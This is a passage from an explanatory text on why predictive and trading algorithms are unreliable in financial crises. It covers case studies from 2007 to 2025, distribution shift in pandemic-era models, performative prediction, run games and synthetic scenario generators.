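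The funds did not publish their trades, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a strategy to approximate them. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better, in proportion to the gap. Between 7 and 9 August it lost 6.85%, or 7.6 standard deviations based on 2006 volatility. At the borrowing levels they thought typical, a fund would have lost a little over a quarter of its capital. The strategy regained 5.92% on 10 August, so a fund that held on for the whole week without borrowing would have lost only 0.43%. Many funds could not hold on because their lenders or their own risk limits had forced them to sell on the 8th and 9th.

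Khandani and Lo infer that one or more large funds sold their holdings in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, and many funds had similar holdings because they had found the same patterns in the same historical data. Khandani and Lo stress that the evidence is indirect, but the rapid rebound fits this account well, since the losses should have lasted if the strategies had simply stopped working. In their later paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), they used transactions data and simulations to date a small unwind to 45 minutes on 1 August and a longer one to the morning of 6 August. They also found that traders who normally absorb such sales withdrew some of their capital starting on 8 August.

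Data from 1998 could have badly misled a developer about the crisis of 2007. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its bonds, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. The pressures were similar to those of 2007, with credit losses, demands for more collateral and forced sales. Khandani and Lo ran the same test strategy through that month and found no sign of stress. A model trained on that month's data would have learned that a credit crisis does not hurt market-neutral share trading.

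Price data mostly did not show what had changed. Khandani and Lo suggest that by 2007 more firms traded both credit and shares, so trouble in one led them to sell the other. More money was following these strategies, and the test strategy's average daily return had fallen from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007. To match the 1998 return, a fund would have had to raise its total positions from twice its capital to almost nine times. A model might have detected the danger from data on each fund's borrowing and holdings, but prices alone would have shown a gentle decline in returns, with low volatility, until the week of the losses.

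Khandani and Lo expected a repeat of August 2007 to be milder, because funds had learned how crowded the trade had become. If they were right, the episode changed the market, and a model trained on data from that month would overstate the risk of the same trade afterwards.

### The Flash Crash of May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, when traders were already nervous, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor set it to aim for sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume is a poor guide to demand in a panic, because if other traders pass the same contracts back and forth faster, volume rises and the program sells more, even if no new buyers have arrived.

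Futures prices fell more than 5% in under five minutes. By 2:45 p.m. the standing orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange's systems automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied, and by 3:08 p.m. the futures were nearly back where they had started. Meanwhile, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

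In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every trade in these futures, by account, for that day and the three before it. Among accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little, they labelled the 16 most active high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. They then estimated how each group's holdings moved with prices, second by second, on the three ordinary days, and tested whether the relationship changed in the crash. It changed for the market makers but not for the high-frequency traders, who accounted for about a third of normal volume.

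This counts against a simple version of the two-regime argument. The test detected no separate crisis mode in the market's fastest machines, so three calm days were a fair guide to how they would respond to prices on the day of the crash. The crash came from the size of the sale. The program was trying to sell 75,000 contracts, and the two groups together never held more than 6,000 at any point in the four days. In the terms used earlier, *x* moved far outside its normal range while part of P(*y* | *x*) stayed the same.

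An analyst could have noticed on 5 May how little these traders were willing to hold. The data could not have shown that someone would sell so much with no limit on price, or how far prices would fall before other buyers came in. Steady behaviour also does not clear the high-frequency traders of responsibility. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) conclude that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. As prices fell further just before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought minutes earlier.

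### March 2020, August 2024 and April 2025

In March 2020 the pandemic caused a rush for cash across almost every market. The S&P 500 fell 34% in less than five weeks, including 12% on 16 March, and automatic halts stopped trading in American shares on four days. Investors normally buy US government bonds when they are frightened, and at first they did, pushing the ten-year yield down to about 0.5% on 9 March. The yield then more than doubled in nine days, because funds and foreign governments sold even their safest bonds to raise cash, and hedge funds that had bought bonds with borrowed money had to sell too. The Federal Reserve bought about $1 trillion of government bonds within a month.

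In the 2008 crisis, government bonds gained value as shares collapsed. A model trained on that crisis would have treated them as a safe asset, which would have been right only for the first weeks of the 2020 sell-off. Since 2008, government debt had grown enormously, and new rules had made it more expensive for banks to hold large stocks of bonds for resale. Markets had not been through a crisis with both conditions in place.

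On 5 August 2024 Japan's Nikkei share index fell 12.4%, its worst day since October 1987. The Bank of Japan had raised interest rates on 31 July, and weak American employment figures followed two days later. Investors who had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy other assets hurried to close their positions, which pushed up the yen and made the remaining loans more expensive to repay. The Nikkei rose 10.2% the next day, and on 7 August a deputy governor of the Bank of Japan said the bank would not raise rates while markets were unstable.

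The same morning, the VIX, an index of expected volatility that many trading programs use, briefly passed 65 before New York opened. It had reached that level only in 2008 and 2020, during enormous falls in American shares. This time the same reading did not have the same meaning, and the S&P 500 lost 3% on the day. The VIX is calculated from the prices that dealers quote for options, and before the opening there were few quotes, with wide gaps between buying and selling prices. A program that had learned from 2008 and 2020 to sell everything at 65 would have sold close to the low.

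A government announcement caused the market fall of April 2025. After President Trump announced broad new tariffs on 2 April, the S&P 500 fell 12% in four trading days, and within a week long-term government bonds were falling as well. On 7 April a false report that the tariffs would be paused sent shares up by several per cent within minutes, until a denial reversed most of the gain. Two days later Trump paused many of the tariffs, and the index rose 9.5% in a day. The United States had not raised tariffs this much since the 1930s, so there was no modern data on how markets would react. Prices also depended on whether the president would change his mind, which even perfect knowledge of traders' behaviour would not have revealed.

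### Short crises and rescued markets

These six episodes are the best evidence about how markets with many automated participants behave under stress. Most ended quickly, and authorities intervened in several.

| Episode | Fall | Return to earlier level | What helped to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | 22.6% in a day (Dow Jones) | About 15 months | Federal Reserve's promise of liquidity |
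| August 2007 | 6.9% in three days (test strategy, no borrowing) | Nearly all the next day | End of forced sales |
| May 2010 | Over 5% in minutes (index futures) | Under half an hour after the pause | Five-second halt |
| March 2020 | 34% in under five weeks (S&P 500) | Five months after the low | Central bank purchases |
| August 2024 | 12.4% in a day (Nikkei) | About a week | Central bank reassurance |
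| April 2025 | 12% in four days (S&P 500) | About a month | Pause in tariffs |

A program trained on this table would learn to hold, or even buy, whenever prices fell sharply. That lesson would have been disastrous for the pension fund in the autumn of 2008, since American shares lost 57% between October 2007 and March 2009 and did not recover until 2013. It would have been worse in 1929, when the Dow Jones began a fall of nearly 90% that took 25 years to reverse.

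The crisis of 2007 to 2009 is the closest example of a long crisis in automated markets, because programs already handled much of the trading in shares. But it centered on mortgage securities and loans between banks, where people still negotiated most deals by telephone. We therefore do not know how automated lenders and bank treasuries would behave over 18 months of mounting losses. They might rush to raise cash faster than people did. They might also be steadier, as high-frequency traders were for half an hour in 2010, but such a short period is little evidence of how automated systems would behave over 18 months.

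The rescues make the evidence even harder to interpret. If the Federal Reserve had not bought bonds in March 2020, the episode might have become a long crisis. A model can learn from the data that central banks intervene, but this will be true only while they are willing and able to do so.

### Deployed models in the 2020 pandemic

The pandemic tested many kinds of algorithm at once, including some unrelated to markets. In a Bank of England survey in August 2020, about 35% of the banks surveyed reported that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*). The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) reports that the survey covered 26 banks with about 88% of UK bank assets, so the 35% represents roughly nine banks.

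The survey did not measure how much worse the models had become, or what the errors cost. It was also early, because errors in models that predict repayment become apparent only when borrowers default, and in August 2020 many borrowers had permission to postpone their payments. Despite the models' worse performance, half the banks said that machine learning and data science had become more important to them, and none said they had become less important.

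**Credit scoring.** Unemployment in the United States reached almost 15% in April 2020, and a credit model fitted to earlier recessions would have predicted a wave of defaults. Instead, the average FICO credit score rose from about 703 in 2019 to about 710 in 2020. Government payments helped many households keep up with their debts. Lenders also let borrowers skip payments, and a law of March 2020 generally required lenders to keep reporting these borrowers as up to date if they had been up to date before. Job loss led to default less often than in earlier recessions, which is concept shift. The meaning of the model's inputs also changed, because a clean payment record no longer meant that the borrower was making payments.

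In Britain, the government fully guaranteed Bounce Back Loans to small firms, and lenders, as Bholat and colleagues describe, did not assess whether the firms were creditworthy. A model later trained on those loans would learn from borrowers whom no bank had screened.

Government support ended, and by 2023 the share of American credit card debt in arrears was above its 2019 level. A model trained on data from 2020 and 2021 without any information about government policy might therefore wrongly predict that mass unemployment does not harm lenders.

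**Sepsis alerts.** Hospitals had a similar experience with models that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) tracked alerts from a widely used model made by the medical-records company Epic. It compared a week of data from three weeks before each health system's first Covid case with a week from three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled routine operations. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off.

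The absence of healthier patients cannot explain all of this. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have raised the share only to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new or sicker patients. This is a large shift in P(*x*), but it does not show that the model had become less accurate. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and many of the new patients were in real danger. They add that even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their sepsis response for bacteria rather than a virus.

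Later work shows that P(*y* | *x*) also changed. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, studied 431,017 hospital stays in Massachusetts between March 2020 and November 2022. The death rate among patients with Covid sepsis fell from 33.4% to 14.9%, while the rate for presumed bacterial sepsis stayed at about 14.5%. Retraining on the newest crisis data can therefore introduce error as well as remove it, since a model retrained on the first wave would eventually have overstated the risk of death from Covid sepsis by a factor of about two.

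The pandemic does not explain all of these models' weaknesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that one model caught 62% of sepsis cases and gave about six false alerts for every true one. The systems still have some use. The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced alerts, although those hospitals may have improved their care in other ways at the same time.

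**Demand forecasting.** Retailers' models failed more visibly and recovered faster. At the American grocery delivery company Instacart, the accuracy of a model that predicts whether an item is in stock dropped from 93% to 61% in March 2020, as customers emptied the shelves. The usual fix is to train on a shorter stretch of recent data, but this can carry a temporary surge into later forecasts. Suppose a shop that normally sells 100 packs of pasta a day suddenly sells 300. After a week, a forecast based on the average of the last 28 days is only 150, while one based on the last seven days is 300. But when households start eating what they have stored and sales drop to 60, a shop using the seven-day forecast still orders 300 at first.

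A grocer can learn this way because it sees the result of each forecast the next day, and a bad forecast leads only to some spoiled or missing stock. The pension fund learns whether it was right to sell only after the crisis is over, and by then it may have no further decision in which to use what it learned.

### Lessons that carry over

Financial crises closely resemble one another, which challenges the view that old crises can teach us little. Danielsson (2024) takes up this challenge in *Discussion — The Puzzling Persistence of Financial Crises*, responding to the economist Charles Calomiris, who asks whether crises are too unusual to learn from or whether we fail to learn for other reasons. Danielsson's own theory accepts much of this similarity. In a game-theoretic model of AI and financial stability, Danielsson (2024) finds that AI amplifies borrowing, rushes for cash and hidden positions,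 which are causes that earlier crises shared.

The episodes in this section support that list. Investors who had borrowed money were forced to sell after a bad week in 2007, and again in the bond market in 2020 and in Tokyo in 2024. In each case, knowing who had borrowed and what they owned would have helped. These lessons are most useful for decisions made well before a crisis. A fund that borrows little and keeps enough cash for a bad month does not need to know how long the next panic will last.

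Data from past crises is much less useful for predicting timing. Beck (2024) finds that bank runs have become faster, because online banking makes deposits easier to move and social media spreads alarm. In September 2008, customers of Washington Mutual withdrew $16.7 billion, about 9% of its deposits, over ten days. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in one day, and had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning. A warning system that checked deposits once a week would have been of some use in 2008 but could have missed the whole run in 2023.

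Different assets have also been safe in different episodes, as events in the bond market showed in 2020 and 2025. The amount of borrowing a market can bear has changed too, which depends on who else holds the same assets and how quickly they would have to sell.

An algorithm may therefore still rank situations correctly by danger after its probabilities have become wrong. If more borrowing always means more risk, a regulator can still use a model from the 1990s to identify the more fragile of two markets. The early-warning scores in the last section measure this kind of ranking, and a regulator deciding which banks to inspect first needs little more. The pension fund, however, needs the probability itself. If the model's estimate is 4% when the true probability is 11%, the fund will hold when it should sell, even if the model ranks every past and present danger correctly.

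## When the algorithm changes the crisis

A program's accurate estimate of the chance of a crisis can become wrong once other programs act on it. Suppose many funds follow the same rule as the pension fund, and their models all give this morning's fall a 7% chance of becoming a crisis. That is above the threshold of about 6%, so the funds all sell, and the chance of a crisis may then be far higher than 7%. If the algorithm changes the crisis, as the third premise of the central argument holds, the crisis record is a poor guide, because most of it comes from markets in which such programs held few or no assets.

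### A fall that feeds on itself

Take an invented example. Bad news lowers share prices by 5%, and algorithms holding a share *m* of the market sell whenever prices fall. The feedback strength is 0.8, meaning that if algorithms held the whole market, every fall of 1% would set off sales that lowered prices by another 0.8%. If they hold half of it, the first 5% leads to a further fall of 2%, which leads to another 0.8%, and so on. The total fall *F* is the original shock plus whatever the selling adds, so *F* = 5 + 0.8*mF*, which gives

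*F* = 5 / (1 − 0.8*m*).

| Share held by algorithms (*m*) | Total fall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% |
| 0.9 | 17.9% |

A developer whose data come from a market with no algorithms sees a shock of 5% and a total fall of 5%. A feedback strength of 0.2 would have produced the same data, because the formula multiplies feedback strength by zero when there are no algorithms. More years of such data would therefore not help the developer estimate it.

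Data from a market with a few algorithms help only a little. At *m* = 0.1, the total fall is 5.4%. If the developer thinks the original shock was 5.2% when it was 5%, they will estimate the feedback strength at 0.43 and predict a fall of about 8% at *m* = 0.9, when the true figure is 18%.

Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves a general result for models in which the next outcome depends both on history and, through an unknown coefficient, on the algorithm's own action. If nobody took that action in the period the data covers, every value of the coefficient fits the data equally well, but each implies a different error once the algorithm trades.

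Past data can even make the worse model look better. Schmitt compares a forecaster that predicts the full move implied by a trading signal with a cautious one that predicts only part of it, such as a quarter. On past data, the first has no avoidable error and the second has an average squared error of 0.56. But when funds trade on a forecast, their orders use up some of the expected gain. If trading on the full forecast would cancel the whole move, the first forecaster's error in use is 1 and the second's is 0.25.

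A firm can measure the missing coefficient by varying its actions at random, for instance by delaying some sales for a few minutes and comparing the prices that follow. Schmitt shows that the estimate then improves with the number of trials, as in ordinary statistics. Such trials cost little on calm days, but no fund would sell £100 million at random in a panic, when other holders are most likely to follow a large sale. Schmitt also proves that the problem shrinks as the algorithm's trades get smaller, so a small fund can mostly ignore it unless it is one of a hundred running the same program.

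### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a related problem when governments compared policies using statistical models fitted to past data. Many of these models contained a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such comparisons were invalid however well the models fitted the data. The models' equations summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on the policy people expect, so a new policy changes the equations.

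In one of his examples, firms produce more when prices rise unexpectedly, because each firm partly mistakes general inflation for stronger demand for its own goods. If inflation is usually 2% and occasionally 5%, the data will show output rising with inflation. But a government that kept inflation at 5% would gain no extra output once firms expected it.

A model trained on crises in which the central bank stepped in has learned how banks behave when they hope for rescue. If the central bank announces stricter terms, banks may start hoarding cash sooner than they did in those crises. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, extends this argument to neural networks, which he regards as reduced-form models that fit relationships between observed variables without representing the decisions behind them. To predict the effect of a policy, these networks would need examples of policy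 changes in their training data.

Lucas thought past data could usually still support short-term forecasts, because behaviour tends to adapt slowly and forecasters keep refitting their models. He also thought economists could estimate how behaviour varies with a policy rule where authorities follow announced and well-understood rules. Crises often meet neither condition, because behaviour changes within days and authorities improvise. Lucas doubted that any conceivable model could predict the effects of unannounced, arbitrary policy.

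His critique concerns people who revise their decision rules, but in the example of the 5% shock, each algorithm sells by the same rule throughout. The outcome changes only because more of the market follows that rule.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a more general theory that covers both cases. In this theory, a prediction is performative if acting on it influences the outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

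Ordinary training looks for model parameters *θ* that give the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model, and write *D*(*θ*) for the data that arise when model *θ* is in use. The performative risk is the model's average loss *ℓ* on those data:

PR(*θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

A model is **performatively optimal** if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is **performatively stable** if it has the lowest loss on the data its deployment produces, so retraining on that data would return the same model.

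Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In market terms, suppose that after a certain warning sign, a model with an adjustable parameter *θ* gives a probability of 0.5 + *θ* that prices will fall further, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2*θ*. If the model starts with a forecast of 50%, prices fall 70% of the time. When it is retrained to forecast 70%, they fall 74% of the time, and with further retraining the forecast settles at 75%. That forecast is stable because prices then fall 75% of the time.

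The optimal forecast is 83%, although prices then fall only 77% of the time. Exaggerating the danger makes falls more common and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. The model is optimal only by its own loss, and it harms the market more than the stable model does. A trader can also profit from knowing how its actions affect prices. *Performative Market Making* (2025) reports that simulated agents that accounted for their own feedback did significantly better than agents that ignored it, by exploiting predictable price movements.

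Retraining reaches a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Otherwise, the model can swing back and forth indefinitely. A lender that retrains every month could reach a stable point within a year. A crisis model needs a new crisis for each round, so if crises come every 25 years, three rounds would take 75 years. The theory also assumes that *D*(*θ*) stays the same throughout. Finding the optimum is harder because it requires knowing how the market would respond to every model the developer might use. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* and knew of no real-world dataset that records such responses.

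Much distribution shift, such as the shift the pandemic caused, would happen without any model. Performative shift is the difference between the data that arise with the model and the data that would have arisen at the same time without it. Suppose 4% of sharp market falls became crises before funds adopted an algorithm, and 10% did afterwards. If the share rose from 4% to 7% over the same period in similar markets without the algorithm, the algorithm accounts for three of the six percentage points. The distinction matters because retraining can correct for an outside change that has finished, but a model that influences the market changes the data again after it is retrained.

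Usually there is no similar market for comparison. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) finds that researchers can sometimes use natural inaccuracies in a model's predictions to identify the predictions' effect without an experiment, but only if somebody recorded the predictions. Crisis records contain prices and orders but very few of the forecasts that led to them.

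### The run-or-stay game

In a crisis, firms also react to what they expect other firms to do. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) models this as a game in which each firm either runs (sells and withdraws its money) or stays. When one firm runs, the others have more reason to run, which economists call a strategic complementarity.

**Payoffs.** In a simple form of the game, a firm that gets out neither gains nor loses anything. A firm that stays pays a cost *c* and receives a larger benefit *b* if the system survives, so it should stay if the chance of survival is above *c*/*b*. The pension fund's rule from earlier is a special case. The fund gains £2 million by holding if there is no crisis and loses £30 million if there is one. So *c* is £30 million, *b* is £32 million, and the fund should stay only if survival is at least 94% likely.

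A shock leaves the system with strength *s*, the share of firms that can withdraw before it fails. A share *m* of firms use AI and always get out if they try. Firms run by humans that try to withdraw get out in time with probability *p* (which here no longer means the probability of a crisis), and those that are too late end up like firms that stayed. If a share *r* of all firms try to withdraw, the share that gets out is *r*[(1 − *m*)*p* + *m*], and the system fails if this is more than *s*.

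Each firm sees a signal equal to *s* plus a small error of its own, and runs if the signal is below some cutoff. A firm whose signal is exactly at the cutoff cannot tell how many others have seen a lower signal, so it should treat every value of *r* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For that firm, the chance that the system survives is *s* / [(1 − *m*)*p* + *m*].

**Threshold.** At the cutoff the firm is indifferent between running and staying, so this chance equals *c*/*b*. Rearranging gives the strength below which a crisis happens:

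*s*\* = (*c*/*b*)[(1 − *m*)*p* + *m*].

With *c*/*b* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.6, the threshold rises as AI spreads.

| Share of firms using AI (*m*) | Crisis if strength is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

The system survives a shock that leaves it with a strength of 0.35 if no firms use AI, but the same shock causes a crisis if half of them do. The firms that use AI are no more fearful than the human ones, since *c*/*b* is the same for both. The system is safer without AI because 40% of the firms that try to leave are too slow to get out.

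### Sharper signals, shared information and speed

Speed raises the threshold, as the table shows. More precise signals leave it unchanged but make firms act more alike. Suppose half the firms use AI, so that the threshold is 0.40, and each firm's error is equally likely to take any value up to 0.2 in either direction. At a strength of 0.45, 38% of firms try to run and the system survives. At 0.35, 63% try to run and it fails. If better data processing cuts the largest error to 0.05, nobody runs at 0.45 and everybody runs at 0.35. Mild shocks then cause no disturbance, and severe ones cause a complete run. This fits the prediction in Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, that AI will smooth out small shocks and amplify large ones.

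The derivation assumed that firms were unsure what others had seen. If they all buy the same estimate of *s* from one vendor, that uncertainty disappears. With *m* = 0.5, up to 80% of firms could get out if all tried, so at any strength between 0 and 0.8, each firm's best choice is to run if all the others run and to stay if they all stay. The outcome then depends on what firms expect each other to do, and a headline or a sudden price move could lead them all to make the same choice.

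Danielsson and Uthemann argue that a private AI is more likely to run if it predicts that the central bank will respond too slowly, and they recommend lending facilities that open automatically at preset triggers. In the game, a credible promise to replace the funds withdrawn by 15% of firms would lower the threshold from 0.40 to 0.25. Danielsson and Uthemann also propose that supervisors' AI question firms' systems directly to find out how those systems would react.

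### Herding through shared models and data

Herding is when many participants take the same action at the same time. Danielsson expects AI to increase it because only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models, and most firms buy their data from the same few suppliers. Using models with downloadable weights helps only to a limited extent, since developers train them on much the same data. He calls the result a monoculture. Firms with different aims, such as pension funds and hedge funds, could still sell at the same time if they share one view of the risk.

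Supervisors can also mistake agreement between copies of one model for independent evidence. Suppose a supervisor thinks a crisis has a 50% chance of happening, and ten banks' models, each right 80% of the time, all predict no crisis. If their errors are independent, the odds against a crisis are about a million to one. If all ten banks use the same model, the odds are only four to one. Danielsson warns that supervisors who adopt that model too will miss the risks it misses.

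The models can act together without communicating. When one withdraws money, prices move, and the others may respond to the change as new information and withdraw too. If the models keep learning while in use, each also learns from market movements that the others caused.

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models a market in which AI traders share errors. Each AI trader sees the true value of an asset plus two errors, one of its own and one common to all AI traders. If 100 traders made independent errors with a typical size of 1, the average of their errors would have a typical size of 0.1. Meng and Chen estimate a weight of 0.60 for the common error, which raises the typical size of the average to about 0.6, and adding more traders barely reduces it.

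In their model, extreme losses grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*), the same form as in the 5% shock example, where *r* was 0.8*m*. They estimate that *r* is between 0.15 and 0.35, based on the quarterly holdings of 10,957 American institutions between 2013 and 2024. Values in that range would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. They also find that AI can make markets calmer on ordinary days while making extreme days worse.

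These figures are fragile. Meng and Chen infer the share of AI traders largely from how similar institutions' holdings have become, which can have other causes. They estimate the feedback from how slowly prices return to fundamental value, and acknowledge that this does not establish cause. The formula for *r* is also puzzling. In their model, trades move prices less as AI spreads, which ought to weaken the feedback, but the formula divides by this price impact, so the feedback grows stronger.

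A more informative test by Meng and Chen compares how much firms' returns differ from one another in crises and in calm markets. If firms that use AI share their errors at all times, their returns should differ about as much in both. If forced sales by indebted firms drive the losses instead, returns should differ more in a crisis, because firms sell at different speeds. The variance of the differences rose by 8% in stressed quarters among AI firms, which could easily be chance, and by 41% among the others. This favours the shared-error explanation, though Meng and Chen note that the data contain few crisis quarters.

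### Wrong-way risk

Bankers normally use "wrong-way risk" for an exposure that grows as it becomes more dangerous. Danielsson and Uthemann apply the term to trust in AI. Firms first give AI simple, repetitive tasks, which it does well, and then progressively harder ones. The researchers compare this to the Peter principle, by which organisations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do. The hardest task is deciding what to do in a crisis, where the AI has the least information.

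A good track record can hide almost all of a program's risk. Suppose one day in 1,000 is a crisis. The program makes the wrong choice on 1% of ordinary days, losing £10,000 each time, and has a 50% chance of making a £30 million mistake on the crisis day. Over 1,000 days, its ordinary mistakes cost about £100,000, while the expected cost of the crisis day is £15 million. More than 99% of the expected loss comes from the crisis day, which four years of good results may not include.

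There is good support for the claim that AI is least reliable in a crisis, because crises are rare and markets have changed so much. Danielsson and Uthemann forecast that firms will trust it anyway because competition will push humans out of the decision, but so far most large trading firms say they have kept AI out of it. People have also seen few crises, so the lack of data is a reason against using AI only if human decision-makers would do better. Danielsson argues that people differ more from one another than AI systems do, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake.

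### How algorithms could steady a market

The run-or-stay game leaves out a good deal, including bargain hunters who might buy once prices fell far enough. It also treats *p* as fixed, although humans may find it harder to get out once machines have left. If *p* fell from 0.6 to 0.2 when half the firms adopted AI, the threshold would stay at 0.30. Ordinary technology may already have made people nearly as fast as machines, as the run on Silicon Valley Bank suggests. If *p* is 0.95, going from no AI to full AI raises the threshold only from 0.475 to 0.50.

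Danielsson and Uthemann accept that AI could stabilise markets. When it predicts that a shock will pass, it holds or buys, and can do so faster than people. *AI financial crises*, a VoxEU column on their work, says that AI may raise or lower systemic risk, depending partly on how severe the shock is and on the AI's objectives.

Variety among algorithms helps in the same way. In the 5% shock example, suppose algorithms that sell when prices fall hold half the market, and others that buy with equal strength when prices fall hold 30%. The total fall is then 6.0%, compared with 8.3% without the buyers. Whether AI brings such variety may depend on its type. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that simulated LLM agents were less prone to runs and more varied than reinforcement learners.

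But buyers have limited cash and, if they have borrowed, lenders who can demand it back. Suppose a shock of 10% forces the buyers to sell as well. The total fall is then 28%, compared with 12% if they had kept buying. A developer with data only from small shocks would conclude that these algorithms make the market safer, which is true for small shocks but not for this one.

Better objectives could also help. If every firm were patient enough for *c*/*b* to be 0.2, the threshold with full AI would be 0.20, lower than the 0.30 with no AI and less patient firms. A pension fund that has borrowed nothing could give its program such an objective, because it can wait years for prices to recover. But a bank that relies on short-term loans cannot become patient by changing its software, because it may fail if it is the last to leave. Its *c*/*b* depends on how much it has borrowed and how soon it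 must repay, so limits on borrowing would lower the threshold whether people or programs make the decision.

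## Generating synthetic crises from past data

Past crises are few and today's markets have different participants, so developers often create artificial crises for training or testing. These are synthetic scenarios, meaning artificial paths of prices or other variables, and the model that produces them is called a generator. The pension fund's team could turn two recorded crises into 10,000 synthetic ones and check how its program would act in each. The assumptions built into the generator determine how much more the team would learn from the 10,000 than from the two.

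### Resampling and rescaling past returns

The simplest generators reuse recorded returns and need no training. In a block bootstrap, a developer cuts this record into blocks of consecutive days, draws blocks at random (sometimes the same one twice) and joins them into a new path. Drawing whole blocks preserves some of the tendency of bad days to cluster. No synthetic day can be worse than the worst recorded day, but a path that draws several bad blocks in a row can lose more than any recorded period did.

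*LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2026) uses a block bootstrap as a benchmark for a portfolio of 60% American shares, 30% government bonds and 10% gold. The blocks and the period of interest both last 63 trading days, about a quarter, so every scenario is a 63-day stretch that really happened after November 2004.

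A developer can create a more severe crisis than the one recorded by rescaling the data, for instance by multiplying every return from the autumn of 2008 by 1.5. This deepens the crisis without changing its pattern. Government bonds gained value in 2008, so they gain even more in the rescaled version, and a test that uses it would not include bond sales like those of March 2020. Pooling crises helps somewhat. Soleimani combines 2007–09, the Covid crash and the inflation shock of 2022 into one table of volatilities and correlations, then mixes it with a table from calm years, giving the crisis table more weight in more severe scenarios.

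### Fitted statistical models

A statistical model replaces the recorded days with an equation. In the widely used GARCH model, the variance of tomorrow's return depends on today's return *r* and today's variance *σ*²:

*σ*²(tomorrow) = *ω* + *αr*² + *βσ*².

A fitting routine finds the values of the GARCH parameters *ω*, *α* and *β* that make past returns most probable. A computer then draws a random return, updates the variance and repeats. Suppose *ω* is 0.02, *α* is 0.1 and *β* is 0.88, with returns in per cent. If volatility is 1% and the market falls 6%, the next day's variance is 0.02 + (0.1 × 6²) + (0.88 × 1²) = 4.5, and volatility rises to 2.1%. GARCH paths therefore alternate between calm and volatile periods, as real markets do.

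These models can produce days worse than any on record, but the estimated losses depend on the method. For the portfolio above, Soleimani estimates a loss of at least 4.9% in one quarter out of 20 using the bootstrap, and at least 7.9% using a GARCH model with heavy-tailed shocks. The estimates differ partly because GARCH starts from volatility on the day of the calculation.

Other models add crashes directly. *time2time* (2025) uses a jump-diffusion model, which combines small random moves with occasional jumps and has a setting for the jumps' severity. A developer can make the jumps as severe as they like, but the size of the crash then comes from the developer rather than the data.

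### Adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) needs no equation for prices. It consists of two neural networks. The generator *g* turns random numbers *Z* into an artificial path, and the discriminator *d* takes a path and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise

E[log *d*(*X*)] + E[log(1 − *d*(*g*(*Z*)))],

where *X* is a real path, and adjusting the generator to lower it. If training succeeds, the discriminator can no longer tell real paths from artificial ones.

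*Quant GANs* (Wiese, Knobloch and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to the S&P 500. The model computes each day's volatility and average return from the random numbers of earlier days, and the day's shock from its own random numbers, so volatile days can follow one another. The generated paths resembled the data more closely than those of a typical GARCH model, both in the distribution of returns and in the clustering of volatility. But the data ran from May 2009 to December 2018, starting two months after the market's low and leaving out the crash of 2008. Wiese and colleagues also assume that returns are stationary, meaning that the process behind them does not change over time, and distribution shift violates this assumption.

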